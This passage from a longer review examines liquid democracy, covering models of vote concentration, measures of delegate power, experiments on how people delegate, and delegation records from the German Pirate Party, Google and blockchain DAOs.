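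The founder's expected weight is easy to calculate when γ is 0 and each delegator names one person. In a group of *t* members, the next newcomer delegates with probability *d*, and a vote delegated to a random member reaches the founder with a probability equal to the founder's share of the votes. Each arrival therefore multiplies the founder's expected weight by 1 + *d*/*t*. This makes the expected weight roughly *t*ᵈ (up to 13 percent higher), as for the most competent voter in Berinsky and colleagues' upward model. If half of the newcomers delegate, growth from 1,000 members to a million raises the founder's expected weight from about 36 votes to about 1,130. Gölz and colleagues also proved that the largest weight almost certainly grows at least as fast as some power of *t*, so the high average is not due to a few rare cases.

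Moderate herding does not necessarily speed this up. Gölz and colleagues considered a version of the model in which γ is 1 and everyone who votes gets one extra point of popularity. Ada, Ben, Carla and Emma then have 3, 2, 1 and 2 points. Six of the eight points lead to Ada, again 75 percent. The two versions agree because a final delegate with weight *w* has *w* − 1 delegations behind them, so the people on that delegate's side always have a total of 2*w* points. Popularity affects which of these people a newcomer names, but the vote reaches the same final delegate.

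In this model, people delegate only to members who joined before them, which rules out cycles and gives founders a large advantage. Gölz and colleagues find it plausible that most delegations go to more experienced members. They also suggest that the members could be ordered by competence instead of seniority, so that people delegate only to someone more competent. With γ at 0, this version is the same as the upward model.

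### Two names instead of one

Gölz and colleagues propose that delegators who trust several people should name more than one and let an algorithm choose among them. When a newcomer names two people, the simplest algorithm follows both chains to their final delegates and gives the vote to whichever delegate holds fewer votes. If the fifth member of the cooperative names Carla and Emma, the algorithm picks Emma, because she has only her own vote, while Carla's chain leads to Ada, who has three.

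Gölz and colleagues proved that if delegators name two possible delegates each and γ is 0, the largest weight in a group of *t* members is almost certainly log₂(ln *t*) plus a term that stays bounded as the group grows. The logarithmic part is 2.8 for 1,000 members and 3.8 for a million, so a thousandfold increase adds about one vote to the largest weight. With one name each, the same increase multiplies the founder's expected weight by about 32 if half of the newcomers delegate.

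This happens because a heavy delegate gains a vote only if both of a newcomer's names lead to delegates who are at least as heavy. If delegates with at least five votes hold a tenth of all votes, the chance that both names lead to such delegates is one in a hundred. If the next level up holds about a hundredth of the votes, the chance that both names lead to that level is about one in ten thousand. The proof includes another factor that grows with the weight, but repeated squaring soon overwhelms it. Computer scientists call this "the power of two choices" and use it to spread work evenly among machines.

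Assigning newcomers one at a time may not give the best overall result. The ideal algorithm would consider all the delegates people have named at once and choose among them to minimize the largest weight any final delegate holds. Gölz and colleagues also require it to count every vote that can reach someone who votes, since it could otherwise keep weights low by discarding votes. They proved that this problem is NP-hard even if nobody names more than two people. Getting within a factor of ½ log₂ *V* of the optimum, where *V* is the number of people who vote, is also NP-hard. With 1,024 voters, that factor is five.

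These are worst cases, and the simulated networks were much easier to solve. A standard optimisation program found the best solution for groups as large as any that had used liquid democracy by 2018, and the simple algorithm found one nearly as good in a fraction of the time.

### What the simulations depend on

Gölz and colleagues simulated groups of up to 5,000 members in which delegators named either one possible delegate or two, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The maximum weight was much lower with two names, even in small groups, and the reduction was nearly as large when γ was 1 as when it was 0. A third name reduced the maximum weight only a little further. Much of the benefit remained when only some delegators gave a second name, which matters because many people trust only one person enough to delegate to them.

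The improvement comes from the algorithm. When Gölz and colleagues instead picked one of each delegator's two names at random, the maximum weight was already high in groups of 100 and looked much like the maximum weight when each delegator named only one person. If γ is 0, naming two people and picking one at random is the same as naming one person.

The algorithm does not prevent concentration when herding is strong. With γ at 2, one voter received nearly all the delegated votes, whether people gave one name or two. In those runs, 99 percent of delegators named the same person twice, and nearly all of them named the heaviest voter, which left the algorithm almost no choice. For some values of γ above 1, the heaviest voter gained even more votes when people gave two names than when they gave one, because each newcomer then added twice as much to that voter's popularity.

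Gölz and colleagues call this degree of concentration "wildly unrealistic" and conclude that large values of γ do not describe how people would name several delegates. But they had no delegation records to check this against, because the data protection officer of the German Pirate Party could not share the party's data. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) uses the same kind of exponent and reports that nobody has measured it for delegation networks. The case for having people name two delegates is therefore strong if γ is at most 1, but we don't know whether it is. If γ is 2, the largest share of the votes no longer shrinks as the group grows, and the safety theorem doesn't apply.

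An algorithm that chooses people's delegates would have considerable power. To avoid suspicion that it favours one side, Gölz and colleagues would run it before anybody votes, when the delegates' decisions cannot affect its choices. Delegators could then see who had received their vote, and cast it themselves if they disliked the choice. The researchers would not require delegators to name a second person, because some might name a celebrity so popular that the algorithm would almost never pick them.

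### The power of people who delegate

Models of liquid democracy differ considerably in how they represent power, as Grossi and colleagues observe in their survey. In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Zhang and Grossi (2020) wanted a measure that covers delegators as well as final delegates, since delegators can withhold votes that a final delegate relies on.

Zhang and Grossi started from the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. It defines a member's power as the probability that their joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one, when every other member is equally likely to join or stay out. A coalition wins if it has enough votes. In their version, a coalition gets a member's vote only if it contains that member, their final delegate and everyone between them in the chain of delegation.

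Their example has four voters, and it takes three votes to win. The voters can be Ada, Ben, Carla and Dev. In the star, Ben, Carla and Dev all delegate directly to Ada. In the chain, Dev delegates to Carla, Carla to Ben and Ben to Ada, as they did in the vote on the boiler.

| Member | All vote directly | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
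| Carla | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dev | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |

Ada has a weight of 4 in both the star and the chain, but she has twice as much power in the star because she can win there with any two of the others. In the chain, she needs both Ben and Carla, who are as indispensable as she is. Dev has no power in the chain because his vote reaches Ada only if Carla and Ben are also in the coalition, and Ada, Ben and Carla already have enough votes to win without him.

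Zhang and Grossi proved that some of these patterns hold in general. Delegating never increases a member's own power, a delegate has at least as much power as anyone who delegates directly to them, and a delegator never loses power by bypassing an intermediary.

The index describes the situation before people have decided whether to go along with their delegates. If all three delegations still stand at the count, Ada decides alone in the chain just as she does in the star, so the 0.25 in the table would poorly describe her power on that day. It is more useful as a measure of how much she depends on others beforehand, and it shows that she depends on Ben and Carla even if they never use their power.

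### Groups whose members want power

Zhang and Grossi then used the index to simulate people who care about their own power as well as accuracy. Each person tries to maximise their power, raised to an exponent α, multiplied by the probability that their final delegate is right. They consider only accuracy when α is 0 and give power equal weight when α is 1.

The simulated groups had 30 agents whose accuracy averaged about 75 percent, and each pair of agents had a 75 percent chance of knowing each other. Agents either all chose at the same time or took turns, each switching to a randomly chosen agent it knew if this improved its result, until no agent could improve its result by switching.

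Groups that cared more about power appeared to end up with a more equal distribution of it, because their members rarely delegated. With α at 0, most agents delegated, and chains averaged about 5.5 steps when agents took turns. The average fell to about 1.2 with α at 0.25 and about 0.5 with α at 1. At α = 1, very few agents delegated, so the group had almost returned to direct voting and power was fairly equal.

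The result for intermediate values of α is less reliable than the comparison between the two extremes, because many of the intermediate runs did not reach a stable state. With α at 0.25, only about 17 of the 50 runs did so within 50 rounds, compared with all 50 at α = 0 and at α = 1.

Zhang and Grossi also found that when fewer agents delegated, power was more equal but accuracy was lower. But they measured accuracy as the average competence behind a vote, which can rise while the group's own accuracy falls, as the star example in the previous section shows. The group here had hardly any accuracy to gain from delegation. If 30 independent voters are each right 75 percent of the time, a majority of them (at least 16) are right in 99.7 percent of cases.

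The simulations probably underestimate the danger of ambition. An agent can refuse to delegate its vote, but it cannot campaign for the votes of others. Voting also takes no effort in this model, so an agent's only reason to delegate is to gain accuracy. In an organisation whose members have no time to study most questions, many would delegate even without gaining accuracy, and the few who wanted power could collect their votes.

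### Power before anyone has delegated

Zhang and Grossi's index takes the delegation graph as given. *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert, 2023) measures how much power the rules and the social network give a member before anyone has chosen a delegate. In its model, each member delegates with some probability to a random neighbour and otherwise votes yes or no with equal probability. A member's power is the probability that changing their own vote would change the result.

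In simulations on several types of network, power was most unequal in networks that had grown by preferential attachment. Members whom many others could choose as a delegate had the most power. Colley and colleagues also simulated proxy voting with 100 members, only some of whom could receive delegated votes. As delegation became more common, these potential delegates gained power and the other members lost it. The gap between the two groups was wider with 20 potential delegates than with 50.

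When anyone could delegate to anyone, delegation had the opposite effect. In one example, 13 members' own votes have weights of 1, 2 or 3, as they might in a company where members hold different numbers of shares. If nobody delegates, the heaviest member can change the result 51 percent of the time and the lightest members 15 percent of the time. If each member has a 90 percent chance of delegating, these figures rise to 70 and 57 percent.

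With so much delegation, nearly all the votes often end up with one or two people, and everybody has a similar chance of being one of them. Delegation therefore equalises the chance of becoming powerful here, rather than power itself. For someone worried about super-voters, the distribution of votes after delegation matters more than the equal chances beforehand.

### Votes that delegators can take back

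Grossi and Nitsche argue that voting weight exaggerates the power of delegates in long chains, because delegators can always suspend a delegation by voting themselves. A delegate's voting weight counts everyone who delegates to her, directly or indirectly, so it is the number of votes she would cast if nobody else voted. They call this her potential weight and propose replacing it with the number of votes she can expect to cast.

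Suppose that each of the other members votes directly with probability *q*, independently of the rest. A delegator's vote reaches Ada only if neither that delegator nor anybody between them and Ada votes. For a delegator *d* steps away (*d* is now a distance), the probability of this is (1 − *q*)ᵈ. If Ada votes, her expected weight is therefore

1 + Σ (1 − *q*)ᵈ,

where the sum covers everyone whose delegation can reach her. With *q* at 0.5, the star gives her 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 votes and the chain 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875. The same calculation for the others shows how many votes each could expect to cast if they voted:

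| Member | Potential weight | Expected weight, *q* = 0.5 | Expected weight, *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada in the star | 4 | 2.5 | 3.85 |
| Ada in the chain | 4 | 1.875 | 3.71 |
| Ben in the chain | 3 | 1.75 | 2.85 |
| Carla in the chain | 2 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Dev in the chain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If half of the members usually vote, Ada's position at the end of the chain gives her hardly more than Ben has, which supports Grossi and Nitsche's warning that the end of a chain has no special importance. If only one member in twenty votes, the chain gives her almost as much as the star does, and both give her close to the potential weight of 4.

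For larger groups, Grossi and Nitsche compare a delegate who has 10,000 direct delegators with one at the end of a chain of 10,000. With *q* at 0.5, the first can expect to cast 5,001 votes and the second about 2. Nobody would form a chain of 10,000 people, though, and the figures change a good deal with *q*. A very long chain gives its final delegate about 1/*q* votes, which is 2 if half of the members vote, 20 if 5 percent do and 100 if 1 percent do.

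### Expected weight as a measure of network centrality

In August 2026, Grossi, Nitsche and four co-authors connected expected weight with measures of centrality, which network scientists use to find the most important points in a network. Their paper, *Power in Liquid Democracy* (the same main title as Zhang and Grossi's paper), describes a walk that starts at a random member and follows the delegations. At each member, the walk continues to that member's delegate with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise stops. Ada's expected weight is the probability that the walk ever visits her, multiplied by the number of members. Network scientists already knew this measure as Random Walk Decay centrality.

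PageRank, the better-known measure that Google's founders devised for web pages, counts repeated visits as well as first ones, which makes a difference only in cycles. Grace and Hugo, who delegate to each other, each have an expected weight of 1.5 under Random Walk Decay if *q* is 0.5, because whoever votes has a 50 percent chance of casting the other's vote too. PageRank gives each of them 2 because the walk can return to them repeatedly. It also gives 2 to every member of a larger cycle, while Random Walk Decay gives 1.75 to each member of a cycle of three.

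Grossi and colleagues proved that expected weight is the only measure that satisfies five conditions when everybody has at most one delegate:

- A member who is alone in the graph has a power of 1.
- A member's power does not depend on people to whom no delegations connect them, even indirectly.
- Removing a member's own delegation does not change that member's power.
- If a delegator switches from one person at the end of a chain to another, the combined power of those two stays the same and nobody else's changes.
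- If somebody without a delegate starts delegating to a person who has neither a delegate nor any delegators, the recipient gains a fixed fraction of the delegator's power.

Most of these conditions are hard to dispute. The third is more contentious, since delegating can reduce a member's power in Zhang and Grossi's index, but it makes sense if the measure describes what members could do by voting themselves instead of delegating. The fifth makes power decline with distance, and the fraction it mentions is 1 − *q*, but none of the conditions determines how large that fraction is. If it is 1 and the graph has no cycles, the measure equals the potential weight that Grossi and Nitsche wanted to replace. The conditions therefore support the form of the measure but cannot show that potential weight is very inaccurate in practice.

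A computer can calculate expected weight exactly and quickly even for large networks, whereas Zhang and Grossi had to estimate their Banzhaf-style indices from 15,000 random coalitions each time. But expected weight counts votes, so like the simpler measures of concentration, it does not capture a member's ability to change the outcome.

Grossi and colleagues also want platforms to use such measures to find a small set of members who represent the rest, for example for a discussion panel. Their method assumes that panellists keep the votes they receive, and makes the support of the least-supported panellist as large as possible. In a single chain, it chooses evenly spaced people, whereas choosing those with the highest expected weight could fill the panel with neighbours from the end of one long chain.

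### Would a ban on chains reduce concentration?

Grossi and Nitsche conclude that transitivity "does not play a significant role in the accumulation of power". A delegate at the end of a chain can lose many votes at once to someone in the middle, as Ada did to Ben, but no intermediary can take votes from a delegate whose thousands of delegators chose them directly. Grossi and Nitsche argue that if a platform banned chains or made votes lose weight along them, people would delegate directly to whoever they expected to vote. The ban could then strengthen the most powerful delegates.

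This argument is partly convincing, because the star in the previous section has a super-voter but no chains. Zhang and Grossi's model also suggests that people who care about power prefer direct delegation. They proved that if anyone can delegate to anyone else, no stable outcome contains a chain of more than one step, and they constructed a stable outcome in which all delegators choose the most accurate agent.

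The claim that chains contribute little is much weaker. A vote from three steps away is less likely to reach the delegate than one from a direct delegator, but there may be far more people three steps away. Grossi and Nitsche say that a path of delegations, however long, can add no more than one vote to a delegate's expected weight. The 2026 paper limits this to cases in which people vote directly at least half the time. The general limit is (1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the probability that a person votes directly, or 19 votes per path if *q* is 0.05. Many paths can share their last few steps, so even a limit of one vote per path allows a large total.

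Gölz and colleagues' growth process provides a test. Suppose 1,000 people join a group one at a time. Each newcomer names a random earlier member as a standing delegate, but votes directly with probability *q*. This is the process described earlier, with 1 − *q* in place of *d*, so the founder's expected weight is about 36 if *q* is 0.5. On average, only about seven people name the founder directly, and their own votes make up fewer than four of the 36. Most of the rest arrive through chains of delegates, even though half of the members vote directly.

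Now suppose that the platform bans chains, so that a delegate can cast votes but not pass them on. If nobody changes their delegate, the founder's expected weight drops to about 5. It rises again if people who used to reach the founder through others now name the founder directly. The last column shows how many of them would have to do so before the founder had as many votes as before the ban:

| Probability of voting directly | Founder's expected weight with chains | After a ban, with the same choices | Share who must switch to the founder to cancel the effect |
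|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 4.7 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 722 | 8.1 | 76% |

When half of the members vote, Grossi and Nitsche's warning is reasonable, because a ban backfires if more than one in sixteen of these people switch to the same well-known person. When only one in twenty members votes, the founder already has most of the votes, and a ban backfires only if more than three quarters of them do so. Some would more likely choose a friend who votes, or not switch at all. But the votes of those who kept a delegate who doesn't vote would be lost, so the founder could have fewer votes and still hold a high share of those counted.

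A single value of *q* for everyone is also unrealistic, as Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge. They expect people to vote more often when they care about the topic, have time or think that a lot is at stake. If so, a super-voter's weight would shrink on the most important questions and grow on routine ones. But members who delegated everything years ago and no longer log in have a *q* close to zero on every question. A delegate supported mostly by such members has an expected weight close to the potential weight, so the right to take a vote back does little to limit that delegate's power.

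## Experiments with human voters

In the models so far, whether delegation helps or harms a group depends on how often people delegate and whom they choose. Two teams have measured this by having groups vote on questions with known answers, with delegates casting some of the votes. One team found the results encouraging for liquid democracy. The other found that people delegate too readily and that groups do better when everyone votes.

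### Choosing among acquaintances

Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments in 2022 with 168 people, in places such as classrooms and company workshops. They wanted participants who knew one another at least slightly, since people have little basis for choosing a delegate among strangers. Five of the groups answered questions on four topics each, and the last group on twelve. Each topic, such as recognising landmarks or predicting football results, had eight yes-or-no questions.

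Participants saw only a description of the topic before deciding whether to answer its eight questions themselves or delegate all of them to a named member of the group. That member could delegate the topic too, so chains could form. At the end, everyone answered the questions they had delegated. This let the researchers compare the result with delegation to the result when everyone voted, for the same people and questions.

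Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases (46 percent). The rate ranged from 22 percent on one topic to 80 percent on another. People who knew less about a topic delegated more often. According to the researchers' fitted curve, someone who was right 43 percent of the time, the average in the weakest of four competence groups, had about a 60 percent chance of delegating. For someone who was right 88 percent of the time, the average in the strongest group, the chance was about 36 percent.

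Participants also preferred more competent delegates, but only slightly. The rank correlation between people's competence and their attractiveness as delegates was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The real preference may be stronger, because eight questions measure competence poorly. For example, someone who is right 75 percent of the time scores below five or above seven about one time in five. Still, the team's most general theorem requires only a slight preference.

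Votes were spread fairly widely. Among the people who voted directly, 15 percent received one other vote, 6 percent received two and about 5 percent received five or more. The researchers found no evidence of concentrated power in 31 of the 32 delegation graphs, one for each combination of group and topic. In one experiment, though, more than half of the votes went to a single participant. The researchers also noticed that the number of people who together controlled half of the votes was roughly the square root of the group's size. In a group of 49, that would be about seven people, compared with 25 if everyone voted directly.

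Berinsky and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy was more likely overall to find the right answer than direct voting. The design may have favored liquid democracy in two ways. First, when a delegation failed because of a cycle or because the delegate did not finish the survey, the researchers counted the delegator as having voted directly, so no votes were lost. There were only four cycles, each between two people. Second, participants may have put less effort into questions they had already delegated, which would make direct voting look worse. The researchers checked for this by looking at how much time people spent.

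A bigger weakness is that the data include only 32 delegation graphs, each used for eight questions, so a few lucky choices of delegate can affect the whole comparison. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* that the advantage over direct voting was not statistically significant.

### Delegating to known experts

Mooers and colleagues (revised June 2026) made choosing a delegate as easy as possible by telling everyone who the experts were. In their first experiment, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. Each participant received a message naming a colour and giving the probability that the message was right. One participant in five was an expert, whose message was 70 percent reliable. The other messages were between 50 and 70 percent reliable, and only the recipient knew the exact figure.

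Non-experts could vote or delegate, and each delegated vote went to an expert chosen at random. Experts had to vote, so delegations could not form chains. In some rounds, non-experts could abstain instead of delegating, which also leaves the decision to others but gives nobody extra votes.

The researchers first proved that delegation can always help in such a game if there are at least two non-experts and some messages are barely better than a coin toss. If everyone votes, a person with a nearly worthless message could improve the group's chances by delegating, so universal voting is not a Nash equilibrium. But because everyone wants the same outcome, the strategies that make the group most accurate must be an equilibrium. Those strategies therefore include some delegation and make the group more accurate than universal voting does.

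The possible gain is small, however, and the group achieves it only if people rarely delegate:

| | Group of 5, one expert | Group of 15, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate if the message is less reliable than | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| Predicted share of non-experts who delegate | 21.5% | 16.2% |
| Accuracy if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy with the best use of delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
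| Accuracy with the best use of abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |

In the group of five, two delegations give the expert three of the five votes, enough to decide alone. If all four non-experts have messages that are 60 percent reliable, the group is right 71.7 percent of the time when everyone votes, 72.0 percent when one person delegates and 70 percent when two or more do. A non-expert who compares their own 60 percent with the expert's 70 percent will want to delegate, but whether this helps the group depends on what the other three non-experts do. In the group of 15, mistaken delegation can lower accuracy much more than good delegation can raise it. If all twelve non-experts delegated, accuracy would drop to about 77 percent.

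The 300 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, each played 40 rounds over video calls. They delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as predicted. In a group of five, doubling the predicted rate raises the chance that the expert decides alone from 20 to 58 percent, if people choose independently. When participants could abstain instead of delegating, they abstained 40 percent of the time, about as often as the theory recommends.

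The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The researchers ran two versions of the game with two group sizes each. Delegation did worse than universal voting in three of the four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The two methods led to the same decision more than 70 percent of the time, so few cases could show which was more accurate.

Mooers and colleagues also simulated the experiment 100,000 times by drawing at random from the real participants, and looked only at decisions on which the two rules being compared disagreed. Universal voting did better than delegation in 70 percent of the simulated experiments with groups of five and in 67 percent with groups of 15. It did better than abstention in only 44 percent with groups of five and 31 percent with groups of 15.

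In groups of five, the most common result was that universal voting got 54 percent of the disputed decisions right, not 70 percent, and delegation got 46 percent. Since the rules disagreed in about a quarter of the simulated decisions, universal voting was roughly two percentage points more accurate overall. Simulation also cannot add information that the original decisions lacked, and 70 percent is well short of the 95 percent that researchers usually want. The box game is therefore good evidence that people delegate too much, but only weak evidence that their groups did worse as a result.

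### Experts of uncertain accuracy

Mooers and colleagues worried that the exact percentages had encouraged people to delegate by leading them to compare their own number with the expert's. People also voted against their own message about one time in ten, usually when it was weak, perhaps because they thought they should disobey a 55 percent message nearly half the time. In the second experiment, people therefore relied on their own eyesight instead of messages.

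In this experiment, 550 online workers watched 300 dots move across a screen for one second. Five percent of the dots (3 percent in the largest groups) drifted together to the left or right, while the rest moved at random. Participants guessed the direction of the drift. Half of them could then delegate their vote, and the other half could abstain. The groups had 5, 15 or 125 members. The experts were the 20 percent of each group who scored best on the previous 40 tasks.

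These experts were only slightly more accurate than the other participants. They were right 63 percent of the time on the easier version, compared with 58 percent for the others, and 59 percent on the harder one, compared with 55.5 percent. Participants judged their own accuracy almost perfectly on average, but they believed that the experts were right 71 percent of the time on the easier version and 70 percent on the harder one. Some people had reached the top fifth through a lucky streak that did not last. A platform that recommends delegates based on a short record could mislead its members in the same way.

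Delegation was more than twice as common as abstention in groups of five and 60 percent more common in groups of 15. The researchers did not know what participants believed about one another, so they could not calculate an ideal delegation rate here. The finding that people delegated two to three and a half times too often therefore comes only from the box game.

Universal voting was the most accurate rule at every group size, and delegation was the least. Accuracy under all the rules rose from about 65 percent in groups of five to between 90 and 95 percent in groups of 125. In the simulated repetitions, universal voting beat delegation 87 percent of the time in groups of five, 97 percent in groups of 15 and 95 percent in groups of 125. This is considerably stronger evidence than that from the box game, although only one real group of 125 could delegate.

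The box game may have favoured universal voting because none of its messages were worse than a coin toss. Universal voting still came first in the dot task, even though 9 percent of participants were wrong more often than right over 120 tries on the easier version, and 12 percent on the harder one.

### Why people delegated so much

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people overlook the harm of concentrating votes. A participant may think only about the expert's advantage and forget that others are delegating to the same expert. In the box game, even participants whose messages were at least 65 percent reliable delegated more than 37 percent of the time in groups of five, and abstained only 9 percent of the time. In groups of 15, they delegated 27 percent of the time and abstained 13 percent. Delegating could make their vote at most five percentage points more reliable, and the group lost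 an independent opinion that was nearly as good as the expert's.

Another possibility is that participants distrusted the other non-experts and wanted the experts to outvote them. But they learned after each round how many others had delegated, and this had almost no effect on what they did next. If they had worried about too many uninformed votes, learning that most people were delegating should have reassured them.

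The researchers suggest a simpler test, in which one person distributes votes among computer programs of known accuracy. If people still gave too many votes to the best program, the reason could not be that they failed to anticipate other voters. All the delegates in both teams' experiments were human, so this test would also more closely resemble the choice of someone who can delegate to an AI agent.

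### Why the verdicts differ

| | Acquaintances | Box game | Dot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 14 to 50 | 5 or 15 | 5, 15 or 125 |
| What people knew about delegates | personal impressions | exact reliability | who had scored well recently |
| Who could receive votes | anyone, by name | experts, at random | experts, at random |
| Chains | yes | no | no |
| When people decided | before seeing the questions | after receiving a message | after giving an answer |
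| Alternatives tested | everyone votes | everyone votes, or abstention | everyone votes, or abstention |

Participants delegated readily in all the experiments by both teams, but the experiments differed in how much a good delegate could add. In the experiments among acquaintances, the strongest sixth of participants were right 88 percent of the time and the weakest sixth 43 percent. Because there were only eight questions, luck exaggerates this gap, but it was probably still much wider than the gap of about five points between experts and the rest in the dot task.

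A wide gap in accuracy between experts and other voters makes heavy delegation much less dangerous. If the expert in the five-person box game were right 90 percent of the time instead of 70, the group would be right 79 percent of the time if everyone voted and 90 percent if everyone delegated. Mooers and colleagues chose a modest gap partly because any assumption about how much experts know is controversial. Their results therefore apply best to groups whose members are all somewhat informed, and less well to questions that only a few people understand.

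The number of possible delegates also matters. In the box game, all delegated votes went to one person in five, whereas acquaintances could choose anyone and mostly chose different people. Delegation chains did not cause the poor results, since Mooers and colleagues did not allow them.

Finally, Berinsky and colleagues did not let anyone abstain, so it is unclear how much of the benefit they found came from good delegates and how much from less informed people not voting. In their confidence-based model, in which people choose delegates at random, all of the benefit comes from less informed people not voting, and abstention would provide it without giving anyone extra votes. But when members want different things, those who abstain have no say. Delegation does not automatically solve this. Mooers and colleagues analysed a three-person example in which the expert might not share the others'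 goals, and found that delegation and abstention could do equally well on average.

### Popularity, time and stakes

Short experiments are good for measuring how often people delegate and how well they recognise competence, but they show much less about how a super-voter emerges. Berinsky and colleagues asked survey respondents to name a delegate but did not show them how many votes that person already had. They report that any voter on existing platforms can see the complete delegation graph. In the box game and the dot task, each delegated vote went to a randomly chosen expert, so popularity could not attract more votes. So none of these experiments can provide the measurement of herding that, according to *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, is still missing.

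The experiments also don't show how delegation develops over time. The box game assigned new experts and formed new groups each round, and people in the experiments among acquaintances made a separate choice for each topic. So nobody could build up a following over months or keep the votes of members who had stopped paying attention.

The stakes were also low. Participants in the box game earned $25.50 on average for about 90 minutes, those in the dot task earned $4.92 for about 20 minutes, and Berinsky and colleagues offered no reward for correct answers. Participants gained no personal advantage from holding many votes, so they had no reason to campaign for votes, trade them or bribe the people who held them.

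## Records from party, company and blockchain platforms

Some platforms have used delegation for years, and their databases record who delegated to whom and how each delegate voted. The best-documented platforms belong to a political party, a company and several DAOs. They differ in whether delegates can pass on the votes they receive and whether everyone starts with the same number of votes. Both differences affect what their records can show about transitive delegation.

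### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily copies of the Pirate Party's LiquidFeedback database from August 2010 to November 2013. Every member had one vote, and delegates could pass on the votes they received. The platform's 13,836 users cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, about 77 per proposal, and made 14,964 delegations.

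Most voters had no delegations, a small group had many, and only 38 people had more than 100. Voting weights roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.38, so voters with a given weight were only about 2.6 times as common as voters with twice that weight. The Gini coefficient for direct delegations received rose over the three years, but it leaves out any concentration added by delegation chains. Pairs of members who delegated to each other (on different topics) became rarer over the same period.

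Members seem to have chosen delegates for their commitment more than for their opinions. The median delegate voted on 64 issues, compared with 42 for the median delegator and 8 for the median voter. Before delegating, members had agreed with their delegates on 61 percent of the proposals both had voted on, not much more than the 51 percent for two random voters. Delegators also voted fairly often themselves, which lowers a delegate's expected voting weight.

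Kling and colleagues measured power in two ways. A voter has potential power over a proposal if their choice between yes and no settles the result. They exercise that power if the result differs from what it would have been without their votes. Suppose Ada has four votes and Emma and Farid have one each. If Emma and Farid both vote yes, the proposal passes without Ada's votes, but she could block it, so she has potential power. She exercises it only if she votes no.

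In the Pirate Party, potential power grew roughly in proportion to voting weight, but exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, people who could decide a vote reversed the result about one time in three, and the most powerful did so less often. Someone voting by coin toss would reverse it half the time, so super-voters deferred to the other voters more than chance would explain. They still overruled them fairly often, so Kling and colleagues' conclusion that super-voters "use their power wisely" seems a little generous.

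Agreement with the majority also doesn't show who influenced whom. A super-voter may have persuaded other members before the vote, or discouraged them from making proposals that had no chance. Kling and colleagues attribute the super-voters' restraint to careful choice of delegates, public voting and the threat of recall, but see no reason to assume it will last. As Gölz and colleagues note, evidence that super-voters behaved responsibly does not contradict the case for spreading power more evenly.

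The records also show that the Banzhaf and Shapley indices, the standard measures of voting power, underestimated how often super-voters could decide a vote. The Banzhaf index, on which Zhang and Grossi based their own measure, treats each voter as equally likely to vote yes or no. Pirate Party members voted yes about 71 percent of the time, and proposals typically needed two thirds of the votes, so many results were close enough to the threshold for a super-voter to change them. Kling and colleagues made much more accurate estimates with an index that assumes a common tendency to approve proposals and allows for shared opinions about each one.

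The power that super-voters held did some damage, however they voted. After a party congress in 2011, members debated whether a system with such powerful delegates was democratic, and many stopped using it.

### Snacks and logos at Google

Google employees used a voting system with transitive delegation on the company's internal social network, and could delegate by topic, as in LiquidFeedback. *Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) reports on the system's first three years, from March 2012 to February 2015, when about 15,000 employees cast more than 87,000 votes on 370 issues. More than 73,000 of those votes concerned food.

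Only 3.6 percent of the votes were delegated, and 355 delegations were in force at the end. The most popular delegate Hardt and Lopes describe is a vegan who advertised his expertise and received delegations from 14 people before a snack fair. They did not measure concentration, but delegates can hardly have dominated the system as a whole when so few votes were delegated.

The software showed users their "voting power" whenever they voted and prompted them to increase it by advertising for delegations, which rewards people for collecting votes. But it also notified delegators each time someone voted on their behalf, so they could overrule the delegate before the vote closed. Delegates could decline all the votes they had received and cast only their own.

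### One-step delegation in DAOs

In most DAOs, each token carries one vote, and anybody can buy more tokens. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) examines three well-known DAOs: Compound, which runs a lending service, Uniswap, which runs an exchange, and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS). In all three, holders must delegate their tokens before anyone can vote with them, and those who want to cast their own votes delegate to themselves.

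In DAOs today, a delegated vote can generally move only one step, according to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a study of 48 large DAOs. If Carla delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Ada, Ada receives Ben's votes but not Carla's. Calling these systems liquid democracy is therefore a loose use of the term. A token holder who disagrees with a delegate also has to withdraw the delegation before voting, because until then only the delegate can vote with those tokens.

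Even without chains of delegation, a small number of delegates held a majority of the votes. Fritsch and colleagues measured this with the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of delegates who together hold more than half of the votes. On 1 March 2022 it was 8 for Compound, 11 for Uniswap and 18 for ENS, although each had tens or hundreds of thousands of token holders. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) later reported that 50 of Compound's 4,186 delegates held 99.23 percent of the delegated tokens.

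Large delegates seldom outvoted small ones. Fritsch and colleagues compared the biggest delegates, who together held at least 90 percent of the votes, with everybody else. The two groups disagreed on six of 84 Compound proposals and one of ten Uniswap proposals. As in the Pirate Party, delegates had the power to decide a vote much more often than they used it.

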